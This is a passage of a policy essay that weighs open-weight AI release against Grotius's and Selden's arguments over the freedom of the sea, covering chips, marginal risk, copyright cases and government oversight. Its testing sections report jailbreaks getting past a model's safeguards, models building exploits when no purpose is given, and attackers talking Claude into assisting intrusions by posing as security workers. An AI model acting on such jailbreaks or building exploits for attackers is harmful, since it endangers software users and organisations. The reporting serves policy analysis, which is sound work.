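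Secrecy slows this down, but a closed model's success shows rivals what is possible and where to spend their money. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company caught up through its own research or through distillation, so both sides can see the same Chinese model as support for what they already thought.

### Whose chips run the file

Even when a developer publishes the weights, most people can't run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 28 chips with 100 gigabytes each. Its design, called mixture of experts, uses only some of the parameters for each piece of an answer. This saves calculation, but all the parameters normally have to stay in memory because the next piece may need different ones.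 CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's data-centre chips, using a version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 and so needs half the memory.

Most people who want such a model will therefore rent it from a hosting company, which can see their queries, raise its prices or cut them off, as OpenAI could. Because the file is open, though, several hosts can offer the same model, and customers can switch between them. But every host needs chips, which are concentrated in a few places. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* cites an estimate that the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent, so a country that adopts a Chinese model to escape American control may still end up running it on American machines.

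Rohozinski is more hopeful, arguing that Chinese open models can run without a huge data centre. That is true of the small ones. One of his examples is a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters that researchers in Montreal trained further on 20 African languages. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good home computer. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal, from a model stored on the phone. Once they have the phone and the file, they need nobody's permission to use the model. But the open models that come within a few months of the frontier are mostly far too big for a phone, so the short lags in the table are for models that few people could run at home.

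Chips can also still be controlled after a model is published. Kembery quotes a 2024 paper that calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A chip is in one place at a time, a large cluster of chips is hard to hide, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. The United States therefore restricts both the export of advanced chips to China and China's remote use of them. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could undercut these restrictions, because Chinese developers can draw on the abilities of American models. They would still need chips to run the models they trained. Selden's sultan could close the Hellespont with two castles, though not the whole Aegean, and the chip supply is the closest equivalent in AI to that strait.

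## Whether open use harms other people

A developer's loss of control over published weights matters to other people only if some users do harm with the weights. Grotius put a similar condition on the freedom of the sea. In *The Free Sea*, he says that things stay common when one person can benefit from them "without the damage" of another. He quotes the Spanish jurist Vázquez, who wrote that "navigation can be hurtful to none but to him that saileth". Armitage notes that Vázquez also thought sailing unnatural and suicidally dangerous, a view that Grotius left out.

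Vázquez was wrong that sailors endanger only themselves. Ships carried smallpox to the Americas, and Grotius mentions that Roman merchants bound for India took archers on board for fear of pirates. But Grotius did not think pirates were a reason to close the sea. He says Rome could send convoys to protect travellers and punish the pirates it caught, and so could any other free nation. This approach works if somebody can catch the pirates before they do too much damage. That isn't certain when someone uses a powerful AI model to harm others.

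### When a ruler may turn travellers away

Grotius and Selden both discuss the biblical story in which Moses asks the king of the Amorites to let the Israelites cross his land. Moses promises that they will keep to the highway and pay for whatever they use, but the king refuses. Augustine thought the war that followed was just because the king had refused harmless passage.

Grotius makes the same point in *On the Law of War and Peace*, another English version of his 1625 book. He adds that a ruler may not refuse passage merely because he is afraid, even to an army, since it is not reasonable that "the fears of one party should destroy the rights of another". The ruler may instead take precautions, such as making the soldiers cross unarmed or in small groups, posting guards at their expense, or asking for hostages. He may refuse them passage if they are fighting an unjust war alongside his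 enemies.

Grotius sets a similar standard for war in *The Rights of War and Peace* (2005 edition), where he says that fear of a neighbour's growing strength does not justify an attack without "a moral Certainty" of the danger. Starting a war is much worse than closing a road, so we can't infer from this passage what a frightened landowner may do, but it shows how little weight Grotius gave to fear alone.

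Selden draws on the Italian jurist Alberico Gentili to interpret the story of the Amorites. Gentili accepted Augustine's view only where there was no fear of harm and some assurance that none would follow. Selden says rulers have always allowed or refused passage as the public good required. In his view, unless a treaty or custom provides otherwise, a ruler may shut out any merchant or stranger "at his discretion", out of his own "fear or suspition". Selden also cites the French jurist Jean Bodin, who thought a state could expel foreigners in peacetime to stop them corrupting its people's manners.

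The two men therefore set different standards of proof. Grotius would make the ruler show that passage threatens real harm and that precautions would not be enough, so a ruler may find out that he was right to worry only after the army has crossed. Selden would accept the ruler's suspicion and let nobody else review it, which means the ruler can call a commercial rival dangerous without ever having to prove it.

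Selden's examples include compromises. Treaties often barred each side from entering the other's ports with enough warships to cause alarm, but made an exception for ships driven in by storms. In the German empire, a prince could not close a common road without a just cause, and the imperial Diet, an assembly of the empire's estates, decided what counted as one. Selden says this arrangement did not bind independent nations, which had not agreed on such an umpire. Still, it shows that an owner's fears can count even if the owner is not the only judge of them.

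Under Selden's standard, a developer could keep a model's weights private because it suspected that people would misuse them. A worried competitor or citizen could not use the standard to stop another developer from publishing, because the owner of those weights is willing to share them. Only a government, claiming to judge the public good as Selden's princes did, could use his argument against a release.

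Some official warnings come close to this. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models, which American companies already use widely. It found that these models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The foreword compares the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. That equipment spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later paid to remove it. The warning may be right, but if ordinary tests can miss the danger, passing them can't clear a model of suspicion, and the finding would satisfy Selden more easily than Grotius.

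### Harm compared with what would have happened anyway

If a criminal uses a published model to plan a fraud, the model has played a part in the harm. But the criminal might have managed just as well with a search engine. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks next year without a model and 110 with it, and would use the model in 60 of the 110. Counting the attacks that involved the model would give 60, but its release added only 10, because the other 50 would have happened anyway by other means.

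*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for assessing marginal risk and finds that the research of the time was not good enough to measure it. Much of the difficulty lies in estimating the harm expected without the release, which depends on everything else an attacker could use, including older open models, closed models, and ordinary tools such as textbooks and hacking software.

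The comparison should use closed models as attackers can get them, with the developer's filters on and someone watching for misuse. Many published tests don't do this. When CAISI compared the abilities of GLM-5.2 and American models, it turned off the American models' outer layer of safeguards to see the most they could do. This is the right way to measure who is ahead. But an open model that is six months behind on such a test may still be the most useful one an attacker can get, if the better models refuse to help or their developers close the attacker's account.

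Marginal risk has another weakness when many developers release models one after another. Suppose each new model adds 5 attacks a year to what the previous one made possible. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little, but after ten releases there are 50 more attacks a year. Grotius argues that a ruler may not turn travellers away on the ground that they could go through another country, because every other ruler could say the same and the travellers would never get through. A developer that publishes a dangerous model because attackers could find another one is making the same kind of excuse, but to justify granting access rather than refusing it.

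A release can also reduce expected harm, because defenders use published models too and the release may help them prevent more attacks than it makes possible. Evidence about what an attacker can do with a model is therefore only part of an estimate of marginal risk.

### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found

Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats this as a main difference between open and closed models. It says open weights bring large benefits to research and business, especially for people with few resources, but their misuse is harder to prevent and trace. The difficulty of tracing misuse is a serious problem for anyone who wants proof of harm before restricting a model. The provider of a hosted model has records of what its customers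 asked, but there may be no such records for a model on a private machine. A lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that no one has been harmed.

Researchers have therefore tried to measure what an attacker could do. Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss as an attacker might, making it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the altered version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

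According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used these tests to find out whether an attacker could bring the larger model up to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the larger model's scores. Only the second question is about marginal risk. By also asking the first, OpenAI avoided the problem of many small steps, because a model that had reached the High level would have failed that test however little it added to its predecessors.

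The test was demanding in one respect, since few attackers could train a model as well as OpenAI's own staff. But the company was judging its own product, and scores on biology questions are limited evidence of whether someone could carry out an attack. The results also come from a 2025 model, and open models have since become far more capable.

In July 2026 CAISI also reported on the safeguards of GLM-5.2. The model refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, such as sabotage. It did not refuse any of the ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits but gave no purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

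In their joint test of Kimi K3 that month, UK AISI and CAISI gave the model 41 known flaws in Chrome. It never managed to use one to run any program it chose on the target, which is the most serious result. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Four publicly released closed models had also already completed the simulated company attack that Kimi K3 finished once, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to it, so a real company with competent security staff would be a harder target.

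Price also affects how many attacks people attempt. AISI estimates that the same simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models got less far, but an attacker may accept that in exchange for about seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.6.

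The July results went out of date in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done in the spring. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work with Anthropic, which sells Claude, and their result doesn't rule out that other techniques would work on it. Their finding about GLM-5.3's abilities does have support from CAISI, which on 17 September called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

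Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser that people use every day. When Mozilla repairs a security flaw in Firefox, it publishes the repair some time before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* that GLM-5.3 could work out the flaw from the published repair and build an attack on it, using about $1,000 of computing. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox. If a victim just loaded a web page, the attacker could have read their files and stolen their saved passwords.

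This is the strongest of these results, because Firefox has about 200 million users and the flaws were real. It shows that a danger exists, but not how much of it comes from publishing the weights. Skilled people could already work out a flaw from its repair, and closed models had reached GLM-5.3's general level of hacking ability months earlier. The release probably helped attackers most if they lacked the skill and a closed provider would have turned them away, but nobody knows how many such attackers there are.

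The combined evidence easily meets Selden's standard. For hacking, it also meets a reasonable version of Grotius's, because testers have shown what the models can do against real software rather than relying on fear. The evidence is thinner for biology, where most of what is public consists of models' answers to questions.

### Taking out the dangerous knowledge first

Grotius thought a ruler who feared an army should have it cross his territory unarmed. A developer can try something similar by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker who wants to undo this filtering must teach the model the missing subject. If the developer instead adds refusals at the end of training, the model still has the knowledge but is trained not to share it.

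*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this for biology. The researchers filtered out documents related to biological threats and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then attacked the models by training them on biological-threat material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted these attacks more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods that developers apply after training, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects.

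The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, just as an army that crosses unarmed can pick up weapons on the other side. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and a larger model may be able to piece together more from what the filter leaves in.

Filtering is also likely to work better for biology than for hacking. A model can be a good office assistant without knowing much about dangerous viruses, but writing an exploit draws on the same understanding of software as fixing a bug. A developer that cuts hacking data, as Moonshot did, will find it hard to tell how much a model's ability to attack software can be reduced before the model also gets worse at repairing it.

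### How open models protect people

A hospital or bank under attack may need to give a model its internal records and the attacker's code. A downloaded model keeps that material private, and no provider's filter will wrongly flag the staff as criminals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in a breach involving OpenAI. It also mentions Antares, a group of open-weight models that the network company Cisco released for finding flaws in code. GLM-5.2 builds exploits on request, which looks like a failure in CAISI's test, but a defender checking whether a flaw is real would want the same behaviour.

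Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says in the article that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted there, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They may both be right, but about different defenders. A company that ships updates to all its users can use a model to find a flaw and fix it for millions of people. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff gets less from the same model and has to wait for others to fix the flaws in what it bought.

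The attack in the Firefox experiment depends on the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it, which Mozilla can try to shorten for all its users. Defenders also benefit during the months when closed models are ahead, if developers give them early access. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview, a closed model, to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The benefit would have been smaller if Anthropic had published the weights on the first day.

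Open weights also make it harder for a developer to exaggerate a model's abilities. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI, running its own copy, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a check without asking the developer. To test a closed model with its safeguards off, as CAISI did, an outsider normally needs the developer's cooperation.

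Some AI safety research requires access to a model's weights. A researcher studying how a model represents a lie, or whether it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, may need to examine the numbers inside it while it runs. AISI warns about the risks of open models, but says its own Model Transparency team relies on them for some of its work. Developers can do this research on their own closed models, but outsiders then have to trust them to report what they find.

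Keeping a model closed does not prevent all misuse either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had got the model to help by claiming to do legitimate security work. Anthropic closed their accounts and warned the victims, but only after the attacks had begun. Any estimate of what would happen without an open release should therefore include the harm people do with closed models.

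### Which uses are like harmless passage

Most people who use a downloaded model are like the traveller crossing a field. A farmer who asks about a diseased cassava leaf or a clerk who translates a letter leaves nobody worse off, and Grotius would have thought it wrong to stop them. A translator who loses work to the model may disagree, but Grotius did not count the loss of a customer as an injury.

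Breaking into someone's network is more like piracy, which neither Grotius nor Selden defended. Searching software for flaws falls between harmless use and piracy. An engineer and a thief may ask the model the same question about the same program, and the harm depends on whose program it is and what they do with the answer. This is why GLM-5.2 could refuse requests when users stated a bad purpose and still help with every exploit when they didn't.

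The comparison with the sea fits these uses poorly, because states can judge voyages one at a time. A ruler can usually tell merchant ships from warships, so he can let the former through and stop the latter. A developer that publishes weights makes one decision for everyone who will ever use them, and it can't undo that decision. It can filter the training data, but it can't restrict each user to harmless uses.

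The sea also gives a pirate a route to his victims without making him more skilful, and he has to bring his own ship, guns and crew. A capable model supplies some of the skill he would otherwise need a crew for. Publishing one is more like providing a pilot who can also aim a cannon to every captain who asks than like opening a stretch of water, though most captains will only want help with navigation.

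How much this matters depends on the worst thing a single user could do. If a model mainly makes fraud or ordinary hacking easier, the damage comes in many separate cases. People can count them, improve their defences and weigh the losses against the benefits, so Grotius's demand for evidence of harm is workable, and developers can learn from each release before making the next. If a model could help one person start a pandemic, a million harmless uses would not outweigh the harm, and the first clear proof of it might be the pandemic itself. A rule closer to Selden's makes more sense for that ability, with the German empire's improvement that somebody other than the owner should decide whether the fear is justified.

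## Whether a thing made at great cost can be common

Even people who would do no harm with a model may have no claim to it if somebody else made it. Nobody made the sea or the other things Grotius thought common, such as air, running water and sunlight. He takes from Cicero the rule that people must keep in common what "nature brought forth for the common use". A frontier model, by contrast, exists only because a company paid for the chips, electricity, data and staff.

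The most serious objection to using Grotius in defence of open weights is that people made the models. Better facts can't answer this objection, because a model would still be something people made even if engineers made it cheaper to run and testers showed that its release was safe. Grotius seems to have recognised the difference between made and natural things, since he called the fire in his example "wholly his". He never asked whether a company that paid to make something must share it, but he discussed what Portugal had spent on reaching the Indies.

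### What Grotius told the discoverers

In the fifth chapter of *The Free Sea*, Grotius supposes that the Portuguese want credit for reopening, at "great labor, cost and danger", a route that Europe had forgotten. He argues that what they deserve depends on their motive. If they meant to show everyone the way, they deserve the thanks and glory that satisfied other discoverers. If they wanted profit, they have already had it, since the first voyages sometimes returned fortyfold or more and made a poor people suddenly rich. If they went first to stop others from following, they deserve no thanks.

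He also doubts that the world needed the Portuguese to make the voyage. Knowledge of the seas was growing daily, sailors were pushing on from each shore to the next, and the Venetians, Bretons, English or Dutch would soon have made it themselves. The Portuguese were not really first either, since merchants from Roman Egypt had traded with India, and Arabs, Persians and Indians had always known the waters off their own coasts.

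The reply about profit is the hardest to apply to AI. Developers seldom publish what a model costs, and the best-known figures are a few years old. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. In 2024 Amodei said that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Returns have been far below fortyfold. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected sales of about $3.7 billion that year and a loss of about $5 billion. Sales and spending at the leading companies have both grown enormously since then.

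The two cases also differ in how much a follower saves. A Dutch merchant who followed the Portuguese saved the cost of finding the route, but he still had to buy a ship, pay a crew and risk drowning. Somebody who downloads a model saves nearly the whole cost of training it. Suppose training costs $100 million and running the model costs $6 per million tokens. If the developer charges $10, the price Moonshot set for Kimi's output, it keeps $4 per million tokens and recovers the training cost after selling 25 trillion. Once it publishes the weights, another host can charge $7 and still make money, because it has no training cost to recover. If the developer matches that price, it has to sell 100 trillion tokens to recover the training cost.

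Some companies publish their models anyway. Moonshot publishes Kimi and still sells access to it, and Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, whoever made them. So a developer doesn't always need to exclude others for a model to be worth building. But if OpenAI and Anthropic are right about distillation, some open developers save money by learning from closed models that others paid to train. Nobody knows how much frontier training would continue if every developer published its models.

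Grotius's claim that others would soon have come is more convincing for AI than for Portugal. Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498, and the first Dutch fleet left for the Indies in 1595, 97 years later. By Raschka's count, the best open model in December 2026 was 93 days behind. A developer that makes an ability available a few months early deserves a reward for those months, which is much smaller than a reward for the ability itself. But the lag may understate how long rivals would have taken alone, since some probably trained on the leader's answers. A short lag also weakens the complaint of people refused a model, because they won't have to wait long for another.

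The remaining reply is that going first gives nobody a right to stop those who follow. The Dutch wanted to make the voyage in their own ships. The equivalent in AI is training your own model, and Grotius would have objected if a developer had tried to forbid that. Taking the developer's file is more like taking the Portuguese charts, which were made at great cost and which anyone could copy. Grotius never argues that Portugal had to hand them over. The Dutch didn't need that argument, because Jan Huygen van Linschoten, who had worked for the archbishop of Goa, published Portuguese sailing directions in the mid-1590s and Dutch captains used them.

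If the weights are more like a chart than a sea, this passage supports competition between developers but doesn't give the public a right to download their models.

### Locke's fish

John Locke gave the best-known argument that work creates property. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he held that people own their labour, and that someone who mixes it with an unowned thing, say by gathering acorns, comes to own that thing, at least where "enough, and as good" is left for others. Locke owned a copy of *Mare Liberum*. As Armitage points out in his introduction to Grotius, Locke also left the ocean unowned, as "that great and still remaining Common of Mankind", but in the same sentence Locke says that a fish belongs to whoever takes the trouble to catch it.

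A model looks more like the fish than the ocean. Training it also leaves plenty for others, as long as the next developer can copy the same web pages. Locke may therefore be more useful to a closed developer than Selden. Locke thinks a man can own the acorns he gathers without anyone's consent, whereas Selden's theory requires people to have agreed to divide common things.

It is less clear whose labour a model contains. Locke thought the turf his servant cut belonged to him, so he could have accepted that a company owns what its engineers make. But the company never employed the novelists and programmers whose work it copied. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether a man who pours his tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted his juice. A novelist whose book goes into a training set is in a similar position. A book of 100,000 words is about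 130,000 tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on some 15 trillion, so her share of the training text would be less than a hundred-millionth, and she can hardly claim the model. All the writers together have a better case, because without their text there would be no model.

Owning a thing is also different from owning every copy of it, so we can't tell from Locke's example of the acorns whether copying a model's weights wrongs its developer. Locke did consider copying in the case of books. In a memorandum on printing in the 1690s, he attacked the London stationers' monopoly on classical authors and suggested that rights over a book should end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing. Even a much shorter limit would outlast the useful life of most models.

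### The writing and code that models learn from

Grotius remarked that Arabs and Indians already knew the sea, and AI developers similarly relied on what other people had done. Open Future's *Exploring commons-based approaches to machine learning* describes a paper by Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, who argue that models depend on a digital commons of material people have shared online. They think much of a model's value comes from that commons, while its makers may take most of the profit. They accept that users benefit too, including some who contributed to the commons, and they leave open whether developers owe anyone direct payment.

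Critics often call this enclosure, after the English landowners who fenced off common pasture, and CircleID uses the word for closed models themselves. The comparison only partly works, because villagers who lost a common could no longer graze their animals there, whereas Wikipedia is still online after a developer has copied it. Its contributors may still lose readers if people get their answers from a chatbot instead of visiting the site. Programmers may also lose out, because many publish code on condition that anyone who reuses it credits them or shares the result on the same terms, and a model trained on that code may do neither.

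It also matters whether the writers had shared their work. People who write for Wikipedia give their work away and may want the model given away in return. A novelist who sells her books never put them in a commons. She wants the developer to ask permission or pay, and publishing the weights for free gives her neither. It may even hurt her, because anyone could then use the model to write competing books. Open weights would therefore address the complaint about the commons but not the one about copyright.

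A developer could answer the first complaint with Grotius's fisherman, who agreed that the sea was common but kept his catch. Text may be common even if not everything people make from it is. But some developers also object when others learn from their models, and a fisherman does not usually claim a right to stop others from fishing with methods they learned by watching him.

Developers can also avoid the dispute by using only text that is out of copyright. A group coordinated by the French start-up Pleias assembled a large collection of such text, Common Corpus. Open Future points out that such collections contain little recent information because most of their text is old.

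### What the courts have decided

American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took and how the copying affects the market for the original. A use is "transformative" if it serves a new purpose. Developers say training is transformative because the model learns patterns in language and doesn't usually give readers the books themselves. Sag notes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that courts had already accepted similar arguments for search engines and plagiarism-detection software.

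Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. When another judge gave final approval in July 2026, authors and publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of an American copyright case and reports that the judge rejected objections that it was too small. Because the settlement compensates authors for piracy, it does not set a price for training on a book that the developer has bought.

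In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a case thirteen authors had brought against Meta. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm. They had presented no evidence of it, and Meta won on that record. Chhabria also suggested that AI-written books could hurt authors by flooding the market, even if the books copied nothing. Sag thinks this "market dilution" theory is wrong because copyright protects an author's expression and doesn't protect the author from competition. The US Justice Department took the same view in September 2026.

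The first appeals court ruling on AI and copyright went against the developer. Ross Intelligence wanted to compete with Westlaw and had trained a legal search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had not made fair use of them (Brinsa 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's tool did not generate text and competed more directly with its source than Claude or ChatGPT do. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested on generative AI soon.

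The largest case, brought by publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft, is still open. In September both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to decide without a trial whether training is fair use. Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Copyright owners filed eight new AI lawsuits that month (Harfield 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*).

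Much of the argument before Stein is about licensing. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, says that strong markets for training licences already exist. Sag replies in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licensing at internet scale is impossible. According to Albanese's *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026), the Justice Department argued that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage.

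The Anthropic settlement gives a rough idea of how much paying for training data would cost. The 482,000 books it covers contain about 63 billion tokens, at 130,000 each. Llama 3.1's training set was about 240 times as large, and at the same rate it would cost some $360 billion. But that rate was a penalty for piracy, and an ordinary web page is worth much less than a book. At one percent of the rate, the bill would be $3.6 billion, which the richest companies could pay and most others could not. Finding everyone who should be paid would be harder still. Sag accepts that collective bodies such as ASCAP, which licenses music, can handle millions of rights, but he thinks the method would fail with billions.

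If courts require licences, the developers that pay for them will have a stronger moral claim to keep their models private. They could make the Portuguese argument about cost and add that they had paid the people whose work they used.

### What protects the weights

Copyright may give a developer's weights less protection than it gives the works the developer copied. American copyright requires a human author and some creativity. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory because hard work alone does not earn copyright. Locke's argument therefore fails, at least as a description of the law. Engineers write the training code, which copyright covers, and choose the data and the model's design. But software then calculates the weights, and no engineer picks the individual numbers, so it is doubtful that copyright covers weights at all.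 In the Ross case, by contrast, editors wrote each headnote.

The European Union also protects some databases because of the investment that went into them, which is closer to Locke. But that right covers collections of separate items that people can look up individually, and a model's weights don't easily fit that description.

Trade secret law suits a closed model better. It protects valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and it doesn't require creativity. It forbids an employee to steal the weights but lets a rival train an equally good model through its own research, and Grotius would have approved of leaving rivals that freedom. The protection ends when the secret becomes public, so a developer that publishes its weights gives it up, and one whose weights leak may be left with a claim only against the thief.

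A developer can protect some of what remains by contract, making customers promise not to copy its service or train competing models on its answers. But if copyright doesn't cover the weights, the developer may have little legal claim against people who never agreed to those terms.

### When others train on a developer's answers

OpenAI and Anthropic say they may train on other people's writing without permission, yet their terms forbid customers from training competing models on output from ChatGPT or Claude. Whether these positions are consistent depends on why the companies object to customers doing this.

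Developers could object to how a rival got the answers. Anthropic says the Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and a company can consistently hold that training is lawful but lying to get the material is not. Alsup drew much the same line between training and piracy, but he applied it against Anthropic. Many websites also have terms that forbid automated copying, and a developer that ignores them can't expect much sympathy when others ignore its own.

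Developers could also object that the rival's use isn't transformative. A chatbot trained on another chatbot's answers does the same job as the original, whereas a language model does something quite different from the novels it was trained on. This difference is real, and the ruling against Ross supports it. But the argument is risky for developers, because news publishers say that chatbots compete with newspapers in the same way. It may also give developers no legal claim, since copyright requires a human author and a chatbot's answers often have none.

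The developers' case is weakest if they object to the learning itself. OpenAI and Microsoft tell the court in New York that their models "learn" from the works they copy, as Hendrix puts it, and a rival's model learns from ChatGPT's answers in the same sense. A developer could say that its answers took labour and money to produce, but the books did too, so if that cost gives a maker the right to stop others from learning from its work, the authors had that right before the developers did.

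## Ownership by companies and jurisdiction of governments

A company that owns a model may not have final control over who uses it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, though no official claimed that the government owned them. Anthropic responded by cutting off access for all its customers, including Americans.

The dispute over the sea depended on the same distinction between ownership (*dominium*) and jurisdiction (*imperium*), which is the authority to make and enforce rules without owning what they cover. Proving that Portugal did not own the ocean would have done little for the Dutch if Portugal could still turn their ships away by claiming jurisdiction over it.

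### Ruling the sea without owning it

Some lawyers wrote that parts of the sea belonged to the Roman empire. In *The Free Sea*, Grotius says they meant only that Rome protected ships and judged crimes there. He argues that this does not prove ownership, because any free nation may do the same. Rulers who charged for fishing off their coasts were a harder case, because collecting rent suggests ownership. Grotius answers that such a charge applies to people, not to the sea. A prince may make his own subjects pay because he has authority over them, but foreigners must stay free to fish.

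He also writes that someone with jurisdiction over the sea "could diminish nothing of the common use" and therefore could not forbid anyone to sail.

By 1625 Grotius allowed rulers much more control over the sea. In *The Rights of War and Peace* (Book II, chapter 3), he accepts that a state with land on both sides of a bay or strait may take possession of the water, if the water is small enough to count as part of the surrounding land. He thinks jurisdiction over the sea is easier to acquire than ownership. A state can acquire it through people, by keeping a fleet in some part of the sea, or through territory, where it can compel passing ships from the shore as if they were on land. A state that protects shipping and marks the shoals may charge a moderate toll. A people may also promise by treaty not to sail beyond a certain limit. But Grotius still holds that a state that has occupied part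 of the sea may not stop unarmed ships from passing harmlessly.

The same chapter explains how the ruler and the owner can be different people. A state that settles empty land usually acquires both rights at once, but they can separate later. If a foreigner buys a farm there, he owns the farm, but the state keeps its authority over it.

The distinction was less useful to Selden. He treated acts such as defending a sea and making rules for it as proof of possession, while Grotius would have attributed many of them to jurisdiction. One of Selden's main documents is a complaint from the reign of Edward I against Reyner Grimbald, a commander of French ships who had seized merchants' goods at sea. The complainants said that English kings had held lordship over that sea for longer than anyone could remember, and had made laws and kept the peace there. Selden took this as evidence that the sea belonged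 to the crown. Grotius could have replied that the merchants wanted a robber punished, and that a king with a fleet could do this without owning the sea.

With AI models the two rights are usually separate, because the company owns the model and the government has authority over the company. But they could be combined again. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that President Trump and other officials favour taking government stakes in AI companies, as the United States did with the chipmaker Intel. A government that owned much of a developer and also regulated it would be more like Selden's king, who held both rights.

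### The order and the letter

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

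Grotius could have accepted most of the order as something a state may do on a sea it doesn't own. It directed officials to set up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, much as Rome sent convoys. It also directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence for developing or publishing a model.

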